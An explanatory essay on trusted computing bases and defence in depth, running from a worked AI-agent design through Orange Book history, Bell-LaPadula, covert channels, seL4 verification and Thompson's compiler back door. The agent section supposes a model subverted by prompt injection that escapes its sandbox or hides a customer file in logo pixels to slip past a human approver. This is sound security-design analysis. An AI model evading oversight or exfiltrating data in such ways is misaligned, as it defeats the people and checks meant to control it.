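# The trusted computing base in safety-critical AI systems, and the limits of defence in depth

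## What it means to trust a component

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for a stated security or safety property of a system to hold. The term comes from computer security, where the US military officially defined it in the 1980s, and designers of AI systems now use it too. Defence in depth is a different approach to the same problem. A designer puts several protective layers between a fault and the harm it could do, so that harm follows only if all the layers fail. Most real systems combine the two approaches, which are easy to confuse.

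The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy (the rules on who may read or change what). According to the same glossary entry, enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defined the TCB as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". This definition is more useful to a designer because it suggests a test for whether a component belongs in the TCB.

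### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, calling a component trusted means that something depends on it. Unlike in everyday English, the word is not a compliment. Everyone who drives over a suspension bridge trusts its cables in this sense, whether or not an engineer has ever inspected them. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traces the usage to the early years of the field, when trusted components were "those that can hurt you" and trustworthy components came with evidence that they would not. The textbook *Schneider on Security* calls a system trustworthy only if it does what users expect and nothing else, despite failures, attacks and operator errors, and there is a compelling basis for believing that it does.

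A component can be trusted without being trustworthy, and this is the dangerous case. Gollmann writes that TCBs "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it", and complains that people treat "trusted" as if it meant "trustworthy". He cites an industry glossary that defines "roots of trust" as components that must behave as expected, because nobody could detect their misbehaviour, and then treats them as a basis for the trustworthiness of the whole machine.

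A designer who finds an untrustworthy component in the TCB can either gather evidence about the component or rearrange the system so that the property no longer depends on it. Gathering evidence takes a lot of work, which is the main reason security engineers want a TCB to be small.

### Trusted for what

A TCB exists only relative to a property. As Lampson (1990) put it in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, "A trusted system must be trusted for something"; there is no absolute notion of a secure system, just as there is no notion of a legal act apart from some country's law.

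His example is a traffic light that must never show green to two conflicting streams of traffic at once. This requirement is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens, and it depends on the light's own circuits and settings. The wider property it serves is that cars do not collide, which also depends on drivers seeing the light and obeying it. A light stuck on red in every direction satisfies the narrow property, but drivers will lose patience and ignore it, and the wider property fails.

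In computer networks, the trusted computing base (TCB) also depends on the security policy. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) describes an office network whose machines may access the web but nothing else on the internet. The TCB for this policy is the firewall, including its hardware, software and settings. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the TCB includes the browser and its settings too, even though the machines haven't changed.

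### The misbehaviour test

To decide whether a component belongs to the TCB for a given property, a designer assumes that every other component works correctly and that this one may misbehave in any way. It may crash, return false answers, leak the data it holds, or do exactly what an attacker wants. If any such misbehaviour can make the property fail, the component is in the TCB. Because the test allows for every kind of misbehaviour, the designer does not have to predict how the component will fail.

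Lampson and colleagues add that a component outside the TCB can still cause trouble by making the system refuse access it should have granted. They call a system "fail-secure" if a fault in an untrusted part can lead to wrong refusals but never to wrong permissions. Wrong refusals do not violate a safety property, but they still matter to users, as with the light stuck on red.

Testing one component at a time can miss components that protect the property jointly. Suppose two filters are placed in series, and the property fails only if both filters do. The test would leave both out of the TCB, because either can fail without harm. The Department of Defense sets a stricter criterion, requiring a designer to build the TCB so that the elements left out of it "need not be trusted to maintain protection", even when all of them misbehave together. The test therefore needs a final round in which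 everything outside the TCB misbehaves at once. If the property survives, the TCB is complete; otherwise, some of the excluded components are protecting the property jointly, which is the structure of defence in depth.

### An agent with a shell and an email account

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model only produces text, some of which is tool calls that name a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software reads each call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as an incoming email, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that following instructions found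 in what an agent reads is often useful, since the agent has to read a tool's documentation and act on it. This makes the harmful cases hard to separate from the helpful ones.

Suppose a company gives such an agent a shell and an email account for work on customer files. The property is that the agent never sends a customer file to anyone outside the company. The design has seven parts:

- The model, which the company runs on its own separate hardware.
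- A tool wrapper, the software that receives the model's tool calls. It starts shell commands and sends email. Mail to colleagues goes straight out, and mail to outsiders waits for approval.
- A sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program to permitted resources. Shell commands run inside it. They can read the customer files but cannot change them or touch the wrapper, which runs on the same machine.
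- A network filter, on a separate device, which blocks every connection from that machine except those to the model and the company's mail server.
- A credential store, on another server, which releases the mail password only to the wrapper.
- A policy author, who decides which addresses count as internal, which connections the filter passes and which files the sandbox opens.
- A human approver, who reads each message to an outsider and allows or refuses it.

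Suppose the model behaves as badly as it can. If it issues a command to upload a file to a stranger's server, the filter blocks the connection, and if it addresses an email to a competitor, the approver refuses it. The model therefore appears to be outside the TCB. Nobody needs to ask whether a prompt injection could subvert it, because the test already assumes that one could. This result depends on the design. If the company had configured the wrapper to send any attachment that the model labelled harmless, the same model would be inside the TCB.

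The wrapper is in the TCB because it could send a file to an outside address without anyone's approval. *APPA* (2026), a design that tracks where an agent's data may flow, likewise treats the contracts that describe each tool as trusted. The network filter is also in the TCB, because the upload command succeeds if the filter passes everything.

The sandbox is also in the TCB, because a command that escapes from it can rewrite the wrapper, which has access to the mail password. If the company moved the wrapper to a different machine, an escaped command would still be subject to the filter and would not have the password, so the sandbox would no longer be in the TCB for this property. This may well take less work than proving that a sandbox has no holes.

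The credential store belongs on the list because it could release the password to a shell command, which would then log in to the mail server directly, bypassing the wrapper and the approver. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, acknowledges more generally that its guarantees hold only if the checked routes are the only routes, and that in production an agent may already hold credentials or have direct access to files.

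The policy author must also be trusted, which is easy to forget. One wrong entry in the list of internal addresses is enough to let the file leave the company, even if every program works correctly. In the 2004 paper, Lampson expects such settings to be wrong most of the time because, although they are simpler than code, less skilled people usually write them and they differ at every installation.

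That leaves the approver, who can break the property by allowing the wrong message. *Agent libOS* (2026), another design for running agents, also counts the human operator as trusted whenever the system accepts an approval. But Lampson requires the specification of each TCB member to be strong enough to enforce the policy, and each member to meet its specification. The approver's specification would have to be "refuse every message that contains customer data". No human can meet this specification, because the model could hide a file in the pixels of a company logo and a careful, honest person would approve the message. The model is therefore back in the TCB. The company can remove both the model and the approver from the TCB by barring the agent from all outside mail.

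The mail server, the operating system under the wrapper and the hardware also pass the test for membership, so the list of seven parts is incomplete. If the company rents the model from an outside provider, customer data normally goes to that provider too. *Kairos* (2026) otherwise allows the agent to be fully adversarial, but has to assume that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. Leaving such items out of the declared TCB does not remove the dependency on them, as *AGATE* (2026) says of the software around its own checks.

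What belongs in the TCB depends as much on the wording of the property as on the design. "The agent never sends a customer file outside" and "no customer file that the agent handles ever gets outside" sound alike, but under the second, every colleague who receives a file from the agent is in the TCB, because any of them could forward it.

The table applies the same test to the same system for two other properties. It assumes that the agent's answers to staff appear on a screen that the wrapper controls.

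| Component | Never sends a customer file outside | Never deletes a customer file | Never gives staff a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Out, if the approver misses nothing | Out | In |
| Tool wrapper | In | In | In |
| Sandbox | In | In | In |
| Network filter | In | Out | Out |
| Credential store | In | Out | Out |
| Policy author | In | In | Out |
| Human approver | In | Out | Out |

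The sandbox's read-only access prevents deletion, so the parts that watch the network and the mail are irrelevant to that property. Correct figures depend on the model, because nothing in the design checks its arithmetic. A company that wants to rule out wrong figures must either find evidence that the model is accurate or add a component that recomputes them.

Published designs vary in the same way. *Right to History* (2026) is designed to produce a faithful record of what an agent did, and its TCB is the kernel that keeps the log, plus the hardware it runs on. *BenchShield* (2026) is designed to keep results honest when researchers test an agent, so it has to trust the computer that hosts the test, the operating system and the validators. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closest to the company's first property. It trusts the signed policy and the services that identify users, decide on requests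 and collect approvals, and it treats everything the model writes as untrusted.

The survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, lists the model's weights and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as part of the TCB. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the survey defines the TCB as whatever would undermine "system security" if compromised, and that property is so broad that almost everything qualifies. Christodorescu and colleagues also place the model in the TCB of many current agents, but they do so because of how those agents are designed. Where the protection consists of training the model "to never do X", the property depends on the model, and the guarantee holds only with some probability.

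### Layers, and the arithmetic of failure

Lampson describes defence in depth as redundant mechanisms that make defects in the TCB less harmful. His example combines a firewall on the network, a sandbox in the operating system and an authorization check in the application, in the hope that an attacker will struggle to exploit flaws in all three at once. He writes that this approach "offers no guarantees, but it does seem to help in practice". Christodorescu and colleagues see the same pattern in current protections for agents, where developers train the model to resist attacks, confine it with isolation and access checks, and ask users to confirm sensitive actions.

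A simple calculation shows how much the two structures differ, assuming that failures are independent. If a property depends on five trusted components, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given occasion, it holds only if all five work. The chance of that is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of failure, nearly the sum of the five individual chances. With three layers of defence, each with a 10% chance of failing, harm requires all three to fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is almost fifty times lower than the chance of failure with five trusted components, even though each layer is far less reliable than each component.

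The comparison makes the layers look better than they are, because their result depends much more on independence. The 5% sum for the trusted components is an upper limit no matter how their failures are related. If all five always failed together, the risk would fall to 1%, whereas the same pattern in the three layers would raise their risk from 0.1% to 10%. A designer can therefore add up the failure chances of a TCB's components without knowing how they are related, but needs evidence that layers fail independently before multiplying theirs.

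An attacker makes both sums worse. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a probabilistic check denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. With a hundred independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The three layers, with their combined failure rate of 0.1%, reach the same figure after about a thousand tries. An attacker who uses a program to generate attempts may need only minutes to go from a hundred tries to a thousand, and a real attacker also learns from each refusal.

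### Fault trees and shared dependencies

Safety engineers draw these structures as fault trees, with the unwanted event at the top and branches leading down to the faults that could cause it. Branches meet in an OR gate if any one fault is enough, and in an AND gate if all the faults must occur together. Each member of a TCB connects to an OR gate at the top of the tree, since its failure alone can cause the event. Layers of defence connect to an AND gate because all of them must fail before the event occurs.

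The drawing also shows how a shared fault undermines layers. Let A, B and C be the separate faults of three layers, and let S be a fault in something all three use, such as one administrator password. Each layer now fails if its own fault or S occurs. The whole system therefore fails if (A or S) and (B or S) and (C or S), which simplifies to S or (A and B and C). S is now an input to the OR gate and can cause failure on its own, so the shared password is part of the TCB, whatever the designer called it. If S has a 1% chance of occurring, the total risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and further work on the three layers can never bring it below 1%. In nuclear engineering, the beta factor is the share of a part's failures that come from such common causes.

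In AI systems, the shared component may be a language model. *AgentKernel* uses language-model classifiers in two of its protective stages, one to screen what the agent reads and one to validate what it does. The paper lists as a limitation that defence in depth "mitigates but does not eliminate" the risk of a classifier failure spreading from one part to another. If the same wording can fool both classifiers, they provide less protection than two independent layers would.

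Diversity among systems helps only where an attack has to get through one system after another. Lampson considers an organization that installs several different systems, all with access to the same critical data. An attacker needs a flaw in only one of them to reach the data. In a fault tree, the systems would be joined by an OR gate, so each added system makes the data less safe, even if the systems fail independently.

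The two ideas can be used together. The company in the example can keep its TCB and put layers around it, such as an alarm on large outgoing messages or a rule that the agent sees only the files for that day's work. A flaw in the wrapper would then do less damage, or none.

Each layer has a TCB of its own. For example, blocking unlisted connections is a safety property of the network filter, and it depends on the filter's hardware, firmware and rule list, and on the person who maintains the rules. The fault tree therefore has OR gates under its AND gate. If three layers each depend on five components with a 1% chance of failing, each layer fails 4.9% of the time, and all three fail together about 0.012% of the time, provided that the fifteen components are distinct and fail independently. If all three layers share one component, they fail together about 1% of the time. An analyst can find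 such a component by listing each layer's TCB and checking for entries common to all of them. In the company's system, one candidate is the policy author, who sets the rules for the wrapper, the filter and the sandbox.

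## The Orange Book: the concept defined for military computers

In the early 1960s a computer typically ran one job at a time in a locked room, and guards and background checks seemed enough to protect its data. Time-sharing ended this arrangement by letting many people use one machine at once from terminals elsewhere. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes what the US Air Force wanted from the new machines. Its Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but sometimes had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to process classified information on a mainframe that people without security clearance could also use. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers cleared for Secret material to write models for analysts who worked with Top Secret data.

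In both cases, the property is that no information reaches a person whose clearance is too low for it. Operating systems of the time could not provide this. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that as trainees in the 1960s, he and a few colleagues wrote a small program that took over a shared computer's operating system to make room for their own jobs. Users also found ways to abort or replace the monitoring programs that staff installed. In 1970 a Defense Department task force concluded that existing technology could not secure a machine open to uncleared users.

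Finding and repairing flaws did little to make operating systems secure. Schaefer writes that teams trying to break into operating systems in the 1970s seemed always to succeed. After the manufacturer had corrected every reported flaw, a new team usually found others, and the corrections often introduced new ones. A team that found no flaws had not shown that the system was free of them, because its search was limited by its resources and imagination.

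### The reference monitor

The Air Force convened a panel of experts, which met between February and September 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's proposal, a component called the reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data against the permissions of the program's user. The reference monitor must be tamper-proof, invoked on every access, and small enough to test completely.

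A monitor is useless if other programs can alter it, because an attacker would start by switching it off. The shared computer Schaefer used in his youth had no protected memory, so any program could access the audit logs of its own activity.

Complete mediation is the requirement to check every access. If a designer exempts some programs, such as the nightly backup, those programs can break the policy, so they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. Checking every access is also slow. One remedy was to make a full check when a program first opened a file and then issue a token that the system could verify quickly. But if the file's owner later withdrew permission, the running program still held its token. Schaefer reports that the special hardware of Multics, a time-sharing system designed partly for security, could revoke access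 at once. Elsewhere, designers thought this too expensive and changed the policy so that a withdrawal applied only to new requests.

If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can know that it resists tampering or that it runs every time, so there is no basis for certifying the system. Schaefer thinks the panel confused size with simplicity. Some companies later capped the length of each software module, and their programmers simply stopped at the limit and continued in the next module, which made the code harder to follow.

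Engineers called an implementation of the reference monitor a security kernel. Researchers liked to say that if "the good guys" wrote the kernel, an enemy could write the rest of the operating system and the system would still be secure. This restates the misbehaviour test. For it to hold, both the kernel and the hardware underneath must be secure. IBM's VM/370 had a small, well-structured control program that gave each user a simulated computer, yet a research team took full control of it in a fairly short time. Many of the flaws they used were in the design of the real hardware, which the control program had copied faithfully.

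### From security kernel to trusted computing base

Some programs that do not enforce the security policy can still break it. A scheduler, which decides whose program runs next, works best if it can see the programs of users at every clearance, but it could then pass information between them by favouring one or another. Designers of several prototypes in the 1970s had to put such programs inside the security boundary, although they did not belong in a minimal kernel. According to Schaefer, researchers responded by calling their systems trusted rather than secure, and by replacing the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base" (TCB). The new term was in use by October 1979, when it appeared throughout *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for MITRE, a research organization that advised the Air Force. Schaefer regrets the change,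 because the new term was vague and designers could now have a TCB without keeping it simple.

The Defense Department published its criteria in August 1983 and made them a departmental standard in December 1985. They are known as the Orange Book because of the colour of their cover. Section 6.3 explains that the trusted computing base (TCB) includes the mechanisms that enforce the security policy and every element that isolates the code and data on which protection depends. The department chose the term so that the criteria could also cover systems without a security kernel, including those whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to analyse completely. The TCB of such a system may be the whole machine.

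A TCB needs hardware support to withstand whatever the elements outside it do. The Anderson panel held that the processor needs, at a minimum, a separate state that protects the security mechanism from ordinary programs.

Section 6.3 also says that a TCB should be as simple as its functions allow, since confidence in it falls as the amount of code grows. In a general-purpose computer, the TCB includes key parts of the operating system, and perhaps all of it. In an embedded system, the policy may concern things that have meaning only within the application, in which case the TCB also includes the relevant parts of the application.

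When a company adds protection to a finished system, the TCB is usually very large. Suppose the company buys a package that checks requests for files, and installs it on an operating system whose printer drivers, backup program and memory manager all run with full privileges. Any of these could read the disk without going through the package, or overwrite the package itself. They are therefore all in the TCB, and the package makes it larger. The Orange Book says in section 6.4 that the TCB of such systems "extends to cover much of the entire system". Evaluators can judge something so complex only by testing, which cannot be exhaustive, so the system has to stay in the lower classes.

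### The classes

The classes run from D, for products that fail evaluation, to A1. The C classes require only discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may use it. The classes above them also require mandatory access control, in which the system compares the label on the data with the user's clearance and the owner cannot override the result. The last column gives Lipner's counts, which include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

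| Class | What it adds to the class below | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Separation of users from one another's data; discretionary control | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and an audit trail | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data; mandatory control over a defined set of users and files; an informal statement of the policy model | 28 |
| B2 | A formal policy model; mandatory control over everything; a TCB divided into protection-critical parts and the rest; a search for covert channels | 6 |
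| B3 | A TCB that meets all three reference monitor requirements and excludes code not essential to the policy | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design and formal verification that it fits the policy model | 4 |

The lower classes differ mainly in what the TCB does, while the higher ones differ mainly in how strong the evidence is that it works. A1, for example, adds no protective functions to those in B3. Each higher division also required more testing by the evaluators. For a C product, the testing team had to design at least five attacks of its own and spend one to three months on the work. For an A1 product, it had to design at least twenty-five and spend three to six months.

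Even class A1 required formal verification of only the design, with weaker arguments that the code matched it. An early draft included a class A2 for systems with verified code, but the drafters removed it in 1983 because no one could yet build such a system. The seL4 kernel later showed that building one was possible.

Schaefer recalls that a MITRE report by Anne-Marie Claybrook proposed letting the developer of each product choose, from a menu, the requirements that suited its intended use. Evaluators would then judge the product against those requirements. Roger Schell, deputy director of the centre that ran the evaluations, argued that procurement officers needed a single scale because they knew how to specify a purchase but could not compare rival technical designs. His view prevailed, so every product rated above C2 had to enforce the military's mandatory policy, whatever its buyers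 wanted to protect.

### The Bell-LaPadula rules

D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula gave that policy its best-known mathematical form. In their model, running programs are subjects, and files and other containers of information are objects. Each has a security level with two parts: a rank *r*, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of categories *K*, such as nuclear matters. Level (*r*₁, *K*₁) dominates level (*r*₂, *K*₂) if *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ and *K*₁ contains everything in *K*₂. Top Secret with no categories does not dominate Secret with the nuclear category, because a general with the highest rank of clearance still has no business reading about warheads unless someone has cleared him for that subject. The model has two mandatory rules:

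- A subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's (the simple security condition).
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's (the star property).

The second rule protects against Trojan horses, which are useful programs with a hidden harmful function. Suppose a Top Secret officer opens a Top Secret file in a text editor that a spy wrote. The editor runs at the officer's level and may read the file, but the star property prevents it from copying the text into an unclassified file, even if nobody has inspected the editor. Under discretionary control alone, the editor could copy the file into one that the spy can read, and every step would be permitted. The rule also stops the officer from writing an unclassified memo while logged in at Top Secret.

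In general, if a subject *s* moves information from object *a* to object *b*, the level of *s* must dominate that of *a*, and the level of *b* must dominate that of *s*. Dominance is transitive, so the level of *b* dominates that of *a*. Information therefore never moves to a lower level, however many programs pass it along, provided that the levels stay fixed and information moves only by reads and writes that the TCB checks. Bell and LaPadula's own theorem is that if a system starts in a secure state and each operation preserves security, every later state is secure.

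### Trusted subjects and covert channels

Offices have to move some information to a lower classification, as when someone removes the secret paragraphs from a report and releases the rest. The model allows for this with trusted subjects, which the star property does not bind. Each trusted subject is part of the TCB, and the theorem gives no assurance that it releases only what it should. According to Lipner, systems that followed the model without exceptions were unusable, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

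Covert channels are a harder problem because nobody grants them an exception. A covert channel is a route by which a program can pass information in violation of the policy. The Department of Defense distinguishes storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can observe, from timing channels, in which one program affects how fast the system responds to another. For example, suppose a Top Secret program and an unclassified program share a disk. The Top Secret program fills the disk to signal a 1 and frees some space to signal a 0. The unclassified program tries to create a file every second and notes whether the system reports a full disk. It can receive the contents of a classified file this way, one bit at a time, without ever reading the file itself.

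A covert channel can operate even when every component of the TCB works exactly as specified. Schaefer notes that any system serving several security levels must have some processes that allocate shared resources, and that an attacker can always use these processes as covert channels, even when they contain no errors. A designer who finds a covert channel therefore has to change the specification, for instance by giving each level its own share of the disk, which wastes space.

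The Department of Defense settled for limiting how fast information could flow down, instead of requiring that it never did. It considered a channel of more than 100 bits per second fast, because many terminals then ran at about that rate, and one of less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, it wanted the TCB to be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. These limits make sense for long documents but much less for short secrets. At 1 bit per second, a program could leak a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length at the time, in under a minute.

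### Why the scheme declined

The drafters expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to the higher classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above: Multics and SCOMP, both made by Honeywell. That year Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to another company. The government adopted the slogan "C2 by '92", and evaluations in the lower classes increased.

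Slow evaluation was one cause. Terms such as "named object" had seemed clear to the people who drafted the criteria, but most evaluators had not been involved in the drafting, and they were often young graduates. They treated each interpretation of a requirement as a precedent. Schaefer writes that these interpretations took from weeks to years and tended to add new requirements, and that some manufacturers gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. When a product did pass, the version on sale was usually several releases ahead of the evaluated one. Lipner adds that evaluators came to demand design documents even for C2 products, so companies hired people to write documents that only the evaluators used.

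The first results surprised the manufacturers. The drafters had named RACF, IBM's security package for its mainframes, as a model candidate for C2, but it received only C1. Lipner recalls that this was because RACF didn't ensure that new files held no remnants of deleted ones, while Schaefer recalls that it was because customers could switch off the audit trail. Either way, IBM was avoiding slowing the system down.

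Government buyers did not create the expected market. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify B2, arguing that the requirement was anticompetitive because only Multics qualified. Others demanded A1 for closed systems where B1 would have been enough. Schaefer admits that most of the centre's own managers would not use the products on its list.

The policy itself suited few users. An earlier military system, ADEPT-50, gave each new file the highest security level of anything its author had opened in that session, and restricted it to people who had access to all of those files. Soon only the author could open new files. According to Lipner, a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages showed that a system based on Bell-LaPadula was almost unusable for email across several security levels, which networks were about to make common. Commercial customers did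 not want mandatory controls at all. The Bell-LaPadula rules prevent disclosure, but banks, for example, worried much more about unauthorized changes to transactions.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. In 2014 its American branch said that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

### The concept and the regime

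Lipner, who took part in the work from the early 1970s, concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and counts mandatory security and its formal models among the dead ends. Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, still defends the single scale of classes and blames the problems on vague wording and a shortage of experienced people. Both accounts are evidence against the evaluation regime, and Lipner's is also evidence against the mandatory security policy. Neither shows that a small, well-analysed TCB fails to protect what it should.

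The strongest evidence against the concept is Lipner's observation that evaluated products did no better than others once people began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s. But 61 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were at B1 or below, where a product could pass with a TCB that covered most of the operating system, and the Orange Book warned that attacks on such products might succeed. The record of the higher classes cannot show that the concept works either, because so few people used those products.

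KVM/370, a version of VM/370 rebuilt around a security kernel, shows that a TCB can be strong for one property and still fail because the rating scale requires another. Schaefer says that it met the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification. It would still have received a D, the rating for failure, because its kernel kept whole simulated computers apart but could not distinguish the individual users inside each one.

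The concept itself has a drawback that the regime did not cause. Customers pay for features and speed, but a TCB simple enough to analyse has to leave out much of both or move it outside its boundary. Manufacturers kept the features, and Schaefer describes the result as operating systems with millions of lines of highly privileged code, surrounded by virus scanners, firewalls and a stream of urgent patches. By the reasoning of section 6.4, these layers of defence do not make the TCB underneath any smaller.

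## The seL4 kernel: what stays trusted after a proof

Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof verifying the code of seL4, a general-purpose operating system kernel, on 29 July 2009. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* still marks the anniversary. The proof came about twenty-five years after the Orange Book's drafters gave up on a class for verified code.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can defeat every protection built on top. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers kept everything they could out of the privileged part. It separates programs from one another and passes messages between them, while file systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000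 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. At the usual estimate of one to three faults per thousand lines, the mainstream system contains many thousands of faults.

### What the 2009 proof established

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the same kernel at three levels. The highest, the abstract specification, is 4,900 lines of formal logic that define the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel. The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The lowest level is 8,700 lines of C. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. Refinement means that the lower level never does anything that the higher one does not allow.

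To prove it, the team defined a relation *R* that holds between a state σ of the specification and a state *s* of the code when the two match. They then showed that whenever *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds. If the two match at the start, they therefore match after every step. So an event that the specification rules out never happens in the code, and one can prove a safety property of this kind using the specification alone.

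Some security properties do not carry over in this way. Suppose a specification allows a request to return any number. Code that always returns another user's password, encoded as a number, refines that specification. Confidentiality therefore needs a separate proof, which the team added later, along with a proof that the kernel enforces its access rules.

In the proof's model, user programs can change anything they have access to, in any way. The theorem therefore covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs, which makes it a mathematical version of the misbehaviour test for everything outside the kernel. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and that no malformed request can subvert it, provided the assumptions hold.

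The proof came to 200,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step). It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Much of the proof work went into more than 150 invariants, statements that must be true before and after every request, such as that each reference points to an object of the right type. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so the work grows faster than the code. According to Heiser, it grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification would take about four times the effort.

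Use in student projects and work on a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. Verification exposed another 144. None were flaws in the algorithms, because the team had found those while proving the executable specification.

### What the proof took for granted

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling and hardware were correct. The table adds two items to that list and compares it with the position in 2026, drawing on the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* and on Heiser.

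| Component | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| C compiler and linker | No longer trusted where a proof covers the binary |
| Assembly code | Trusted; about 340 lines on Arm processors |
| Boot code | Trusted; about 1,200 lines |
| Processor, caches and address translation | Trusted |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Trusted, along with their drivers |
| Specification | Proofs of integrity, availability and confidentiality support it; no proof can show that it matches what users expect |

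Translation validation removed the compiler from the list of trusted components. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) proved that the compiled seL4 binary behaves as the C code does, without having to prove the compiler itself correct. Their method worked on binaries from an unmodified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced the same result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor architecture to have it. Translation validation relies partly on automated solvers, which the seL4 Foundation acknowledges give less assurance than Isabelle does.

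Each proof applies only to particular configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no proof covers start-up or the hardware that restricts which memory a device may reach. The proofs also do not yet cover a kernel running on several processor cores, so a company that switches on a second core loses the guarantee.

An isolated system also depends on code outside the small kernel. A network card, for example, can write straight into memory without passing the processor's checks, and a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. Such a driver belongs to the TCB even though it runs as an ordinary program, and the seL4 Foundation says that developers must verify it for the proof to hold. Klein and colleagues make the same point about the module that allocates memory, which they had moved out of the kernel. Developers can at least keep these parts small. Heiser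 reports that a network driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775.

In July 2026, one of the proof's assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) corrected a critical fault on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory no longer in use. The fault was present in every earlier version, including the verified ones. Verification did not catch it because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct. The release also fixed an error in switching between programs, which the proof likewise assumes is correct.

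The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code around it. This is the project's own count, but it fits the July faults, which were both in places already marked by the list of assumptions. The next release, 17.0.0, came with an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover, and the foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. It does not say whether a language model found them.

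Under the misbehaviour test, the kernel stays in the TCB after verification, because isolation would still break if the kernel misbehaved. The proof makes the kernel trustworthy, but the system still depends on it, so Heiser's statement that verification "takes the kernel out of the TCB" is not quite right. The people who wrote the kernel do leave the TCB, because a mistake or a back door in their C code would have made the proof fail. The compiler also leaves it, because the check on the binary would reject bad output.

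### The compiler that reproduces its own back door

Ken Thompson explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why inspecting source code is not enough to show that a program is safe. He described a C compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts a back door. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it inserts both additions again. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the source, and each new compiler built with the old one will still contain them.

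David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, built by compiling its own source code *s* with itself, and let *T* be an unrelated compiler. The check has three steps:

- Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, contains different machine code from *A*, because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *s* prescribes.
- Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁, to obtain *A*₂.
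- Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has no hidden additions, *A* and *A*₁ follow the same instructions and must produce the same output from the same input, so *A*₂ and *A* are identical. A hidden addition in *A* makes them differ. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the check to several compilers, including GCC, and it detected a Lisp compiler that he knew to be corrupt.

*T* may have faults and even back doors, as long as they do not affect this compilation. To pass the check, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler replaces one trusted component with two that would have to fail together. The gain depends on how independent they are, so two compilers that share an ancestor would be a poor choice. The check also does not detect a back door that is openly present in *s*.

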